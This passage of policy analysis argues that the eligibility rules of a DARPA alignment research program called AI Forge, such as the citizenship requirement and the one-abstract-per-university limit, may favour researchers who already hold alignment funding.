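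Some of the program's rules increase the risk of displacement. Lead researchers must be U.S. citizens or permanent residents, so AI Forge competes for a limited pool. Each university can submit only one abstract per cycle, so it has a reason to choose a professor with a record in the subject, who may already have alignment funding. When DARPA names the winners, outsiders can check how many of the lead researchers had already published on alignment or received grants for it.
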